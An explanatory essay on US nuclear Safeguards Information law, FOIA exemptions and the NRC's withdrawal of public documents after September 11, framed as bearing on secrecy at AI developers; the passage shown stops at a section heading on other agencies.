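# Nuclear Safeguards Information, the removal of public documents after September 11, and the lessons for secrecy about AI developers

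## What is Safeguards Information, and how does it differ from classified information?

Safeguards Information (SGI) is a category in United States law that covers the details of how companies guard nuclear plants and radioactive material, such as patrol schedules, alarm layouts, and the size and weapons of the force that would respond to an attack. It is unclassified, but federal law forbids people who hold it from sharing it with unauthorised people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, defines the category within limits that Congress set in 1980, and widened it after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

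In the same years, the NRC and other agencies withdrew many public documents that were not SGI. Critics say the withdrawals weakened outside scrutiny of nuclear safety, and the agencies reply that some of the documents would have helped an attacker. Companies that train the most capable AI models now withhold information on similar grounds, so the nuclear record is also relevant to AI.

### Openness as the starting point

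Civilian nuclear power in the United States began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened to private companies a field that the government had kept as a military secret. Congress wrote in the Act that the spread of technical information "should be permitted and encouraged" to provide a "free interchange of ideas and criticism", a passage quoted in the physicist Thomas Cochran's 1981 article *Secrecy and nuclear power*. Another section, still in force in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, bars the Commission from restricting information unless a law gives it that power.

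Since taking over the regulation of civilian nuclear plants in 1975, the NRC has had two duties that can conflict. It must make sure that plants run safely and can resist attack, and it must tell the public enough for outsiders to judge whether it is succeeding. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request an agency's records, adds legal force to the second duty. For most of its history the NRC published more than FOIA required, a practice that Karen Cyr, then its general counsel, and Luis Reyes, then its executive director for operations, described as routine in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (2005).

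Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought the agency was much less open about its own failings. His best example is an internal NRC review of January 28, 1976, which covered companies holding material usable in weapons. The reviewers judged security inadequate at nine sites against a single dishonest employee, and at all but one against three attackers with hand-held guns. Five days later Cochran's organisation, which had not seen the review, petitioned for emergency measures. The NRC's staff rejected the request in March, saying existing programmes were adequate. The Commission did not rule until February 1977, by which time it could say that every company had made significant improvements. Cochran was a party to the dispute, and security probably did improve over that year. But the dates come from the agency's own papers, and they strongly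 suggest that secrecy spared the staff an awkward argument.

Courts supported some secrecy about plant security before Congress legislated for it. In 1974, as Cyr and Reyes recount, a federal court in Indiana refused to give opponents of the planned Bailly reactor details of the security measures at licensed facilities, because release could make sabotage easier. The government had relied on FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information, which fit poorly because competition was not the main concern.

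### What Section 147 covers

On June 30, 1980, Congress created a specific legal basis for withholding this information by adding Section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section directs the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of a company's procedures for guarding and accounting for special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. It also covers security measures for source material (natural or depleted uranium, and thorium) and byproduct material (chiefly the radioactive substances that reactors produce), as well as the protection and location of certain equipment vital to a plant's safety. All of this information must specifically identify the detailed measures of a licensee (a company holding an NRC licence) or an applicant for a licence, so the fact that a plant has armed guards would not qualify.

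Even when information matches the list, the Commission must also determine that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on the common defence and security. The disclosure must have this effect by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. Information that would only embarrass a company or alarm its neighbours therefore falls outside the category. "Could reasonably be expected" is a lenient standard, because the Commission needs a plausible forecast but no evidence that anyone has attempted such an act. Even when it makes the finding, the Commission must apply only "the minimum restrictions needed".

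Section 148, the parallel provision for the Energy Department's defence programmes, is broader and covers the design of nuclear facilities itself. Section 147 does not list facility design, so on its face it covers the design of an ordinary power reactor only where the details would reveal security measures or the location of vital equipment.

Congress also set limits on withholding:

- The Act gives the NRC no authority to prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of source material, byproduct material, high-level waste or spent reactor fuel.
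- Section 147 does not authorise the agency to withhold anything from the duly authorised committees of Congress.
- A court may review any determination that the section applies, under the same provision that governs lawsuits over FOIA requests.
- Each time the Commission issues an SGI regulation or order, it must report to Congress what it means to protect and why disclosure would do the required harm. It must also justify, with alternatives, its claim to have chosen the minimum restrictions.

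The NRC also had to report every quarter on how it was applying the rules, but that requirement lapsed on May 15, 2000. Congress therefore stopped receiving regular reports on the system sixteen months before the September 11 attacks, which led the NRC to expand it.

Anyone who violates an SGI regulation, "whether or not a licensee of the Commission", faces civil fines, and a wilful violation is a felony punishable by a fine, prison or both. The NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the final rule that set the present requirements, says the duties fall on every person who produces, receives or acquires SGI and continue after an employee leaves the job. Taken literally, that includes a reporter who opens a leaked security plan.

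### Who may see it, and how they must keep it

The NRC describes SGI as unclassified information that it protects more like classified information than like personal or proprietary data. Access does not require a security clearance, but it does require a "need to know", a criminal records check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and a finding that the person is trustworthy and reliable. The NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2006), a revised draft of the rule, explained that the background check must cover at least identity, employment, education, personal references and criminal history. Some people are exempt from the check because of their positions, including members of Congress who request SGI for oversight and officials who plan for emergencies, but they must still show a need to know. In a licensing hearing, the document's originator or the NRC's staff decides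 whether a participant has that need, and the presiding officer settles disputes.

The detailed list stands in section 73.22 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 73.22. In the text that FindLaw, a legal publisher, gave as current on January 2, 2025, it includes:

- the complete physical security plan for a site, and drawings of security features that the public could not easily observe;
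- alarm layouts, duress codes, patrol routes and lock combinations;
- the size, weapons and arrival times of forces that would respond to an attack;
- the document describing the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, which accompanies a standard called the design basis threat;
- the parts of inspection reports that disclose uncorrected weaknesses in security.

Two items are more open-ended. The first covers engineering and safety analyses that reveal site-specific details, if releasing them would meet Section 147's test of harm. Safety information can be kept secret under this item because an analysis of how a plant might fail by accident can also help someone who wants to make it fail. The second lets the Commission add other information by order or regulation, if that information falls within Section 147.

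The list also reconciles the NRC's rule with what Congress had said about shipments. The NRC cannot withhold routes and quantities as SGI, but the schedules and itineraries of specific shipments count as SGI until ten days after the last shipment in a series. An opponent of waste transport could therefore learn which roads the trucks use, but not when a shipment will travel.

The handling rules resemble those for classified papers. Unattended SGI must be kept in a locked security container. Every page must be marked at the top and bottom, and the first page must name the person who designated the document as SGI. Mailed documents need two sealed wrappers, and the outer one must not indicate what is inside. A computer that processes SGI may not be connected to a network that unauthorised people can use.

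The rules for removing a document from the category are looser. Holders must remove the designation once the information no longer meets the criteria, but only the NRC, or someone acting with its approval or in consultation with whoever made the original decision, may decide that. A commenter on the NRC's first draft of the rule, from February 2005, asked for designations to expire after a set period, such as six months. The NRC replied in October 2006 that designation was not static and pointed to its revised draft, which included a review of SGI documents every ten years. The section as FindLaw gives it for 2025 contains no ten-year review, only the general duty to remove the designation, with no deadline.

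### The widening of 2005 to 2008

After September 2001 the NRC extended SGI by issuing orders to one group of licensees after another, and on February 11, 2005 it proposed to turn those orders into general rules. The NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005) explains that an order binds only the licensees it names, so it would not cover future applicants, and that Commission policy was not to rely indefinitely on orders for requirements that apply generally. The proposal covered more kinds of licensee, including more research reactors and holders of source and byproduct material, and more kinds of information, including detailed emergency planning scenarios and some training material.

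The NRC added a lower tier to the regulations, called Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, for material whose disclosure would do less harm. A research reactor could keep such papers in a locked file drawer, while a power reactor would need a security container. The NRC insisted that Modified Handling information is still SGI despite its name, so the penalties and the need-to-know rule apply and only the storage and marking rules are looser. One commenter suggested labelling the less sensitive material "Official Use Only", a marking that agencies put on unclassified documents they want to keep internal. The NRC declined, saying that information that meets the statutory definition must have the statutory protection. It noted elsewhere that an Official Use Only marking does not guarantee withholding.

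The proposal drew twenty-five individual comment letters and another 622 that were substantively identical. The consumer group Public Citizen (2005) asked the NRC to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had ignored the "minimum restrictions" requirement and was trying to restrict engineering analyses, emergency planning procedures and inspection reports that the public needed. It also complained that SGI lacked the protections against abuse that exist for national security information, where people can challenge excessive secrecy. As an example of the benefits of public access, it said that citizen groups in the early 1990s used NRC information about plants' security capabilities to press the agency into requiring defences against truck bombs. This account comes from the group's own press release, which does not identify the documents, so it is weak evidence of how much the information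 mattered. It does describe the sort of use that a wider SGI category would put at risk.

The NRC answered in October 2006 that it recognised limits to its discretion and had stayed within them, because each category in the rule concerned security measures or their weaknesses. It denied any wish to silence critics and said they could still take part through letters, public meetings, petitions for new rules, requests for action against a licence, and hearings. It refused to create a procedure for appealing individual designations, saying that section 147 did not require one, that one like FOIA's would be cumbersome, and that the public could object to the categories "on a generic basis" by commenting on the rule.

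That reply answers only part of the complaint. The chance to comment on a category in advance doesn't help someone who suspects that an official has stretched it to cover an embarrassing report. Disputes over SGI can reach the courts, because Section 147 provides for judicial review and a person whose FOIA request is refused can sue. One critic therefore overstated the problem by telling the NRC that no recognised channel existed for getting these disputes into court. But the law provides no independent body to check designations when nobody has sued, and people may not know enough about a document to request it.

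In response to comments, the revised draft dropped "site access information", which one commenter feared would discourage workers from making complaints. It also tied the definition of SGI more closely to the words of Section 147 and gave people in hearings a way to contest a finding that they were untrustworthy. The NRC then asked for comments on only the changes and received ten letters: six from industry, two from states, one from a university and one from an individual. It published the final rule on October 24, 2008, and the rule took effect on February 23, 2009. At each stage, the NRC declared in nearly the same words that its requirements were the minimum necessary. It did not explain in the preambles which lighter restrictions it had considered and why those would have failed, although Section 147 requires it to explain this to Congress.

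### What FOIA requires the NRC to withhold, and what it only allows

FOIA starts from the opposite presumption, that an agency must release any requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, the agency must go through the document line by line and release whatever it can separate from the exempt parts. It must also publish some records without any request, including final decisions, policy statements and staff manuals that affect the public, because Congress wanted no "secret law". Cyr and Reyes stressed that Congress had not extended the exemptions after September 11, even though the NRC's own attitude had changed.

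Two of the FOIA exemptions require the NRC to withhold information. Exemption 1 covers national security information properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute forbids agencies to disclose. The NRC uses Exemption 3 for SGI and for Restricted Data, which is information about nuclear weapons and the production of special nuclear material that the Atomic Energy Act itself classifies. The NRC must therefore withhold SGI from FOIA requesters as it does Restricted Data, although SGI is not classified.

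For everything else the law permits withholding and leaves the decision to judgement. Cyr and Reyes gave evacuation routes as an example. Terrorists could use them, but an emergency plan that the public has never seen may not protect anyone. In 2005 the agency relied mainly on four such exemptions:

- Exemption 2, for an agency's internal personnel rules and practices, which some appeals courts had stretched to cover internal material whose release might help people evade the law;
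- Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information from companies;
- Exemption 5, for internal advice and drafts;
- Exemption 7, for law enforcement records, including those whose release could endanger someone's life.

The Supreme Court has since changed two of these grounds, in opposite directions.

Lawyers called the expanded reading of Exemption 2 "high 2". It went back to a 1981 appeals court decision that let a federal agency withhold a training manual for its agents. The task force thought it would cover the security of the NRC's own buildings and the agency's internal analyses of how well plants were protected, without weighing the public interest. But the task force noted that courts were still arguing about the exemption, and that a federal court in Utah had refused in 2003 to apply it to flood maps for the Hoover and Glen Canyon dams. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011),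 a dispute over maps and data about explosives stored at a naval base in Washington State, the Supreme Court ended "high 2" by holding that Exemption 2 covers only records about employee relations and human resources.

Exemption 4, by contrast, became broader. Under the leading test since 1974, information was confidential if disclosing it would impair the government's ability to obtain information or cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied it. The NRC had to argue that helping a saboteur amounted to competitive harm, or that it undermined the security programmes Congress had told the agency to oversee. The agency still used the exemption widely, withholding drawings of particular welds, the effects of fire on certain cables, and the temperature at which seals would be damaged. An outside engineer would want the same information to check a plant's safety. In *Food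 Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for stores' food stamp revenues, the Supreme Court discarded the competitive harm test. It held that information is confidential at least where the company customarily and actually keeps it private and supplies it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

How easily a document can be withheld now depends a good deal on who wrote it. A company's own account of its vulnerabilities is easier to withhold than it was in 2005, while an NRC analyst's assessment of the same vulnerabilities is harder, unless it is a draft or advice, belongs to an enforcement file, repeats what the company supplied in confidence, or qualifies as SGI. This will probably put some pressure on the SGI definition, because SGI is the only security ground for withholding unclassified internal papers that *Milner* left fully intact.

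Agencies sometimes also argue that harmless items may become harmful in combination, which is known as the mosaic theory. Courts have accepted this argument, for example about statistics on cargo inspections at a seaport. Cyr and Reyes understood that agencies used it sparingly and did not think it would normally apply to information already easy to find in public.

### The third level: SUNSI

Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI) is a much larger and looser category below SGI, and no statute created it. *Policy Revision* (Reyes, 2005), a memorandum dated October 26, defined it as information whose loss, misuse or unauthorised disclosure could foreseeably harm the public interest, a company's commercial interests, government programmes or personal privacy. The policy sorted SUNSI into seven groups, including personal records, allegations of wrongdoing and "security-related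 information", the group that matters most here. Staff could see SUNSI without a clearance if they had a need to know and an official purpose.

Reyes stated explicitly that a marking does not decide whether the public may have a document, and the same is true of Official Use Only. Either label can keep a document from the public until someone files a FOIA request, but then the NRC must find an exemption or release it. In practice the most important decision came earlier, when an employee entered the document into the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System (ADAMS), the NRC's electronic library of records. Most outsiders look for NRC records in the public part of ADAMS, and employees had to mark SUNSI entries as not publicly available. The NRC closed the public part for a time after September 11, and again in October 2004, to remove documents.

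The differences between the three levels, drawn from Cyr and Reyes, Reyes and the U.S. Code, come out as follows.

| Level | Who decides | Legal basis | Penalty for unauthorised disclosure | FOIA exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | Officials with classification authority, who apply approved guides | An executive order for national security information; the Atomic Energy Act for Restricted Data | Criminal; civil fines as well for Restricted Data | 1 or 3, both of which require withholding |
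| SGI | The Commission sets the categories; authorised people apply them to documents | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act; 10 CFR 73.21 to 73.23 | Civil fines for any person; a felony if wilful | 3, which requires withholding |
| SUNSI | NRC staff, under internal policy | Agency policy, plus separate laws for some groups, such as the Privacy Act | None in the policy itself; some contents carry penalties under other laws | Whichever fits, usually 4, 5, 6 or 7, which allow withholding; if none fits, the NRC must release |

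Documents from the 2020s may be marked differently, because a 2010 executive order created a government-wide category, Controlled Unclassified Information, to replace agency labels such as SUNSI and Official Use Only.

### The rules in late 2026

The 2008 framework still underlies the system. An NRC guide for licence applicants (2025) cites Section 147 and the same three regulations as the basis for SGI. But the agency is rewriting its rules on a large scale under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and which gave it eighteen months to finish. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), the NRC proposed revising its security requirements on June 23, 2026. It published the proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), in the Federal Register on June 26. The stated aim is to make the rules on security and workers' fitness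 for duty more efficient.

The NRC said the proposal would affect power reactors, spent fuel storage and "entities that handle classified and safeguards information". It would replace several prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, which set a required result and let the company choose how to achieve it. Chairman Ho K. Nieh said the change would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". On September 3 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* described the agency as nearly done proposing the rules under the order, though it still had to finalize them.

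The instructions on wrappers, containers and page markings in 10 CFR 73.22 are highly prescriptive, so they seem like natural candidates for loosening if the NRC extends the approach to SGI. But the NRC cannot change the harm finding, the "minimum restrictions" duty or the exceptions for Congress and for shipment routes by rule, because they are part of the statute, in Section 147.

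## What did the NRC remove from public view, and by what test?

The NRC did not allow SGI or classified papers into its public library, so the documents it withdrew after September 11 fell outside the categories that Congress had defined. The staff had to write their own test for which documents to withhold. The Commission approved one in 2002 and replaced it with a much wider one in 2004, a few months before it closed the library for a review.

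### The website shutdown of October 2001

NRC staff began reviewing the agency's website about two weeks before the agency took the whole site down. The NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0256* (2003), an index of internal records, lists e-mails about the review from September 26, 2001. In a letter to Congressman Edward Markey, the NRC (2004) dated the shutdown to October 10, but slides for a meeting of librarians, the NRC's *Documents of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2002), put it on October 11. The site returned on October 17 without much of its former content. Staff added material back as they reviewed it, with larger batches in early 2002. Altogether the agency removed more than 1,000 documents, according to an NRC press release (2004).

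Accounts conflict on whether ADAMS, the electronic library, closed as well. Cyr and Reyes wrote in 2005 that the agency had temporarily shut the public part of ADAMS. According to the librarians' April 2002 slides, people used ADAMS more while the website was down. The slides were made closer to the event and are probably more reliable on this point, although staff did remove some documents from ADAMS during the review. Calls and e-mails to the NRC's public document room, where anyone could ask for paper copies, doubled after the website shut down. Some came from nuclear plant owners, who had also relied on the website.

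### The list that Markey asked for

On November 15, 2001, Congressman Markey wrote to the NRC to ask for a list of the documents it had withdrawn and its reasons. The agency replied on March 4, 2002 that it would send a list of categories once it had finished its review. It had not done so by October 29, 2004, when Markey asked again. Nils Diaz, the NRC's chairman, sent the categories on December 3, 2004, more than three years after the first request, and expressed regret for an "inadvertent failure".

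Diaz listed eleven categories that the agency had not restored to the website and had also removed from ADAMS:

- emergency plans for reactors, and amendments to them;
- the risk notebooks that inspectors used at each plant, the NRC's computer models of accident risk, and studies of how external events such as earthquakes could damage a reactor;
- reference books on individual plants, tables of data on spent fuel pools, and plants' procedures for abnormal conditions;
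- documents containing the geographical coordinates of facilities;
- "various" reports in the NUREG series, the NRC's line of technical publications;
- inspections that tested plants' defences with mock attacks, and papers on a pilot programme and proposed rule changes for plant security.

Only the two categories in the last line deal with security. The rest mostly describe how a plant works, how it might fail and what people should do if it does, which an outside engineer or a worried neighbour would also want to know. Diaz gave one reason for all eleven categories, that certain documents could reasonably be expected to help terrorists. He named no individual documents, although Markey had asked for them in 2001, so nobody could check whether that reason applied to a particular report.

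The list was also partly out of date when it arrived. Less than a month earlier, the Commission had approved guidance allowing staff to release facility coordinates, risk notebooks and drawings of how fuel is arranged in the pools. Diaz was describing decisions from 2001 and 2002, so he did not strictly contradict that guidance. But the NRC had in effect decided that some of the information it removed in 2001 was too widely available to be worth hiding.

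### The 2002 test: "clear and significant" benefit

For more than seven months after the shutdown, reviewers had no criteria approved by the Commission. The staff proposed some on October 29, 2001, and the Commission asked for revisions. In the meantime, officials cleared or held reports one at a time. The index of internal records includes e-mails headed "Sensitive vs. nonsensitive" and "FSAR sensitive?" An FSAR is a final safety analysis report, the main document explaining why a plant's design is safe.

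The staff sent a revised version, numbered COMSECY-02-0015, on April 4, 2002. The NRC (2006) later attached it to a reply to another congressman, Bart Gordon. Under this paper, the staff would withhold information only if its release could give an adversary "a clear and significant benefit" in a potential attack, and would not withhold information that was general or only marginally relevant. The paper then listed five kinds of sensitive content:

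- plant-specific information that would clearly help someone plan an assault, such as drawings showing where safety equipment stands inside a building;
- physical weaknesses, including details of access controls;
- construction details such as the thickness of walls, for which the public could have "several feet" in place of a number;
- information that clearly would help someone breach a key barrier;
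- the current state of equipment, if it would expose a weakness.

An official who found such content still had to weigh the benefits of withholding it against the drawbacks, and release it if the answer was uncertain. Staff were also to consider other ways of giving the public important information, such as blacking out details or rewriting a document. They did not have to systematically review anything already widely available in ADAMS, so the test applied mainly to new documents and to those the agency had pulled after the attacks.

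The NRC had already restored some material because the public wanted it, including inspection findings, performance indicators, since-corrected weaknesses found in mock attacks, and the locations of licensed facilities. It also brought back the daily report on which reactors were running, without the column of reasons and comments. An index of NRC letters shows that the agency had decided on this by late March 2002.

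The Commission approved the criteria on May 28, 2002, with conditions that Vietti-Cook (2002) passed on to the staff in *Staff Requirements*. One was a "limited audit" of ADAMS, which staff could do by searching for a few sensitive words from documents they had already withheld. This was a weak check for such a large library. The 2001 review had also concentrated on power reactors and certain fuel plants, so it had paid less attention to papers about university reactors and users of radioactive material, which caused trouble in 2004.

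The NRC also did not try to recover paper copies. Until 1999 it paid for collections of its documents in more than 80 local libraries near nuclear sites, and most of the libraries kept them after the funding ended. The agency told Gordon in 2006 that the sensitive part of these collections was small, old and of little use to an attacker, since plants had strengthened their security. During a survey of the libraries, one regional employee removed the collection at the public library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick reactors, but the NRC sent it back. A determined person could therefore still read some of the withdrawn information at a library, which suggests that the policy made documents harder to find more than it made them secret.

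### Why the Commission changed the test

In July 2003 the staff asked to keep the 2002 test and clarify it (Travers 2003, *Update on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information*). William Travers, then the executive director, said the existing guidance had generally worked well. The staff also wanted to release most studies of plant risk, because the information was already public and the agency was increasingly using it in its own decisions.

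Two of the three commissioners disagreed. Diaz wanted to replace "clear and significant" with "could be useful" or "could reasonably be expected", which he thought would give staff more flexibility and better protect information. Edward McGaffigan, who had supported the 2002 test, changed his mind. He pointed out that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had adopted a "could be useful" standard in 2003, and that other agencies were also writing broad definitions. He also worried about mistakes. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, had sent the NRC several sensitive documents he had found in ADAMS.

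Those documents support a new test less than they appear to. McGaffigan himself wrote that some of them, on emergency response, would have met the old standard for withholding. Jeffrey Merrifield, the third commissioner, wrote in comments on Travers (2003) that much, if not all, of the material should have been withheld under the existing rule. If so, the staff had applied the 2002 test badly, and better training would have fixed the problem. Merrifield also doubted that the other agencies' rules compelled the change, because those rules also depended on other factors, such as whether the information was readily available. He warned that the NRC might now withhold entire licensing and emergency planning documents that it had always published.

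Merrifield lost, and on May 7, 2004, the Commission directed the staff to withhold information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists planning or carrying out an attack.

### Why the 2004 test catches far more

The 2002 test required that information be of clear and significant benefit to an attacker, while the 2004 test requires only a reasonable expectation that it would be useful, however slightly. Almost any accurate description of a nuclear plant would be of some use to someone planning to attack it, so nearly all such descriptions meet the 2004 test if it is read literally.

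Section 147's definition of SGI is stricter than the 2004 test in one respect. Both use the lenient phrase "could reasonably be expected", but only Section 147 requires the expected harm to be significant. The 2004 test settled only what the NRC published voluntarily, which was how most readers saw its documents. The NRC could defend the looser test by pointing out that it carried no penalties and that separate rules covered FOIA requests.

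In *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004; SECY-04-0191, October 19, 2004), the staff then turned the phrase into a test that officials could apply. Officials are to consider the possible threats, the harm an attack could do to the public, how the information relates to a plant's security programme, whether it is available elsewhere, whether other holders will keep it private, and any rules of other agencies. The paper still calls for a balance between security and openness, but it does not repeat the 2002 instruction to release information when the balance is uncertain.

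Reyes wrote that withholding design information might hinder an attacker, but that its value depended on how much the attacker already knew. Sometimes, he wrote, it would make more sense to assume the information was public and improve the plant's security. He also warned that strict controls could harm safety if they stopped plant employees from sharing information with one another.

His table of subjects therefore leaves most routine reactor topics "uncontrolled", including the reactor itself, its cooling system, its instruments and the standard accident analyses. The NRC withholds detailed layout drawings, security inspections and weaknesses that a plant has not yet corrected. It also withholds analyses of how explosives would bring down a building, but not analyses of whether the building can withstand the strongest expected wind. The 2004 guidance was more open about risk studies than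 the 2002 criteria, which had named some of them as possible examples of sensitive content. The NRC's slides, *Withholding Criteria*, said the agency would continue to release most information.

For power reactors, the detailed table allowed the release of much that the broad test would have withheld. But it did not cover research reactors or users of radioactive material. And for two subjects, fire protection and emergency planning, staff were to enter every incoming document as non-public and review it only if someone asked, even though the same table indicated that most would not be sensitive.

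### The ADAMS shutdown of October 2004

On October 25, six days after Reyes signed his paper and before the Commission had approved it, the NRC closed public access to ADAMS, its online document library. Scott Portzline, a volunteer researcher with the group Three Mile Island Alert, and several news organisations had told the agency that the library contained floor plans of university nuclear laboratories, showing where they kept radioactive material and what kind it was. Nextgov's *NRC library goes off-line* reported that CNN had carried the story. Staff briefed the commissioners' offices on October 22. When the NRC closed the library three days later, it also closed access to the electronic files for licensing hearings and the staff's papers on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain.

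Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* quoted Portzline complaining that his group had warned the NRC many times without a response, and that the agency finally had to "pull the plug". Lochbaum agreed that the sensitive papers should go, but he wanted the library to stay open during the review and attributed the shutdown to embarrassment, though he had no direct evidence of that motive. The complaint about ignored warnings is better supported. When McGaffigan voted for the new test, he wrote that Lochbaum's examples needed to reach all the staff promptly and that, as far as he knew, this had not happened. Diaz told Markey that the agency could not immediately remove the suspect documents without closing the whole system, which held about 700,000 records and gained about 200 a day.

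Officials described the standard for the review in different ways. The press release on the day of the shutdown said staff should withhold anything that "could be useful, or could reasonably be expected to be useful" to a terrorist, and the first half of that phrase omits even the word "reasonably". The agency's spokesman, David McIntyre, spoke of anything that could "conceivably" be useful. On November 9, when the Commission approved Reyes's paper, Vietti-Cook (2004), in *Staff Requirements*, told the staff to apply its guidance to the whole library as far as practicable and to make sure that "any remaining questionable documents" were removed this time. The staff therefore had to use guidance written for power reactors to judge the documents that had caused the shutdown, which were about research reactors and radioactive materials.

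Markey's second letter also said that, after September 11, the Commission had told its licensing boards to reject arguments about terrorist attacks because such threats were too speculative. He asked why the threat from documents in ADAMS was then serious enough to close the library. Diaz replied that the Commission had not directly compared the two, and had ruled only that an environmental law did not oblige it to consider worst-case security scenarios. That may be legally correct, but the agency still treated terrorism as too uncertain for opponents of a licence to raise in a hearing, yet cited the threat of terrorism when it removed documents they used there. Markey had also heard that one commissioner learned of the shutdown only afterwards. Diaz did not address that point, but said that the Commission had made the decision after consulting the staff.

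### Whole documents or single lines

The review grew into a permanent process, the Sensitive Information Screening Project (SISP). Before September 11 the NRC had placed much of its information in the public part of ADAMS automatically. Under SISP, the staff first checked each document for sensitive content. Cyr and Reyes explained that the staff generally withheld the entire document if they found a sensitive passage and otherwise posted all of it.

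A FOIA request still triggered a line-by-line review, so a 200-page report with one sensitive page could be missing from the library even though anyone who requested it could get the other 199 pages. Cyr and Reyes recognised the mismatch and recommended that anything withheld under SISP should probably also qualify for withholding under FOIA "in whole or in part". Because of the words "or in part", a single exempt paragraph can keep a long report off the website.

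McGaffigan wrote in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2004) that no statute required the agency to publish sensitive unclassified information on its own initiative. This was correct, except for the few kinds of record that FOIA requires every agency to publish. But people cannot request a report they don't know exists. In 2004, Emily Sheketoff of the American Library Association suggested that agencies publish indexes of the documents they had withdrawn and explain how people could get them. This would have addressed much of the problem without revealing the documents' contents.

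In December 2005 the NRC eased the problem for future documents. Its *Control of Security-Related Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information* (2005) encouraged companies handling nuclear materials to put sensitive details in a separate attachment, or to send both a public and a non-public version. It also told them to withdraw, as far as practicable, sensitive documents that they had already made public themselves.

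The mosaic theory could widen withholding further, to items that are harmless on their own. Under the government's rules for classified information, the theory applies only if the combined items reveal an additional connection that the separate items do not, and that connection is itself sensitive enough to classify. Outside classified information, one court let the customs service withhold a company's sales figures, which were harmless alone, because a competitor could combine them with other data to work out the company's production costs.

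The theory's main limit is that it does not normally cover what the public can easily find, but Cyr and Reyes listed two exceptions. An unconfirmed leak does not count as public, and neither does information that was once public but has since become hard to get. The NRC's own removals could create the second exception. If the agency took a report out of ADAMS and few other copies existed, the report might in time become obscure enough to be treated as no longer public. Cyr and Reyes did not propose using the exception this way, but they wrote that the NRC had developed its screening guidance because withholding widely available records under FOIA was hard to defend. Keeping documents off the website therefore also preserved the agency's legal options.

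### One report under both tests

The table shows how an official might judge the parts of a hypothetical 55-page report on fire protection that a reactor's owner sends to the NRC. Another official could decide the middle row differently.

| Part of the report | 2002 test | 2004 test | FOIA request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pages on smoke detectors, sprinklers and fire barriers | Release | Release | Release |
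| 3 pages on which areas depend on the town's fire brigade, and how long it takes to arrive | Probably release, because the benefit to an attacker is unclear and doubt favours release | Probably withhold, because the times could help someone plan an attack | Release, unless an exemption fits |
| 2 drawings showing the exact position of equipment, doors and stairs | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold, probably as confidential commercial information |

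When the NRC screens whole documents, the two drawings keep all 55 pages out of the library under either test. If the owner sends the drawings separately, the other 53 pages become public under the 2002 test. Under the 2004 test, the three pages about the fire brigade keep the remaining 50 out of the library, and only a FOIA request would release them. The NRC could try to withhold those 50 pages under the mosaic theory too, arguing that they reveal a weak point when read beside a site map. That argument would probably fail for general descriptions of sprinklers and detectors, which anyone can find in a textbook.

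From late 2004, no official would have applied either test, because fire protection reports went into ADAMS as non-public on arrival. Even a report containing only the 50 harmless pages would have stayed hidden until somebody asked for it.

### What came back, and when

The NRC restored ADAMS in stages. The staff's Yucca Mountain papers returned on November 3, 2004. The next day the NRC (2004) gave priority to documents for other hearings, followed by papers on which the public had a deadline to comment, and then other reactor documents. By December 3 it had restored some of the files for reactor hearings and for two cases about nuclear materials, and it expected the materials documents to take longest. It did not provide a list in place of the missing papers. In December 2005 it said only that "a large number" of documents were back and that it was still screening others as people requested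 them.

Some material took much longer to return to public view. The agency withdrew its security inspection findings in August 2004 and sealed its inspection files on certain fuel plants that year. According to the NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information*, the agency began releasing the cover letters of security inspection reports in 2006, and in 2007 the Commission told it to edit and release many of the fuel plant papers.

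The fire protection and emergency planning documents stayed hidden for more than a decade. Lochbaum (2015), in *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*, wrote that his organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, discovered the blanket rule only in July 2014. Its *Senseless Deprivation* complained that the NRC had withheld hundreds of fire protection documents that nobody had reviewed and that the plants' owners had not asked it to withhold. These are a critic's accounts, but the 2004 table supports their main point, since it instructed staff to make such documents non-public first and review them later. In November 2014 the Union and four other groups asked the NRC to end the practice. The staff proposed a broader reform the following March, and in June 2015 the commissioners voted unanimously to restore access to documents without sensitive content.

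Lochbaum thanked the agency and was fairly generous about its original decision. He wrote that in late 2004 officials and companies had no shared idea of what "sensitive" meant, and companies had no procedure for marking it. That explains a cautious start better than ten years of the same default, because the NRC published marking instructions for materials companies in December 2005. The 2004 test outlasted the blanket rule, and the NRC's guidance page *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, last updated in January 2023, still relies on SECY-04-0191.

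## What did other US agencies withdraw, and who set the rules?

Other agencies took documents down in the same weeks of October 2001 as the NRC, also without a government-wide rule at first. Attorney General John Ashcroft issued a memorandum that month, but it concerned FOIA requests and did not mention websites. The White House did not instruct agencies on sensitive documents until March 2002. Agencies therefore made most of the early decisions themselves, and the later instructions mainly assured them of support.

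### Ashcroft's promise to defend withholding

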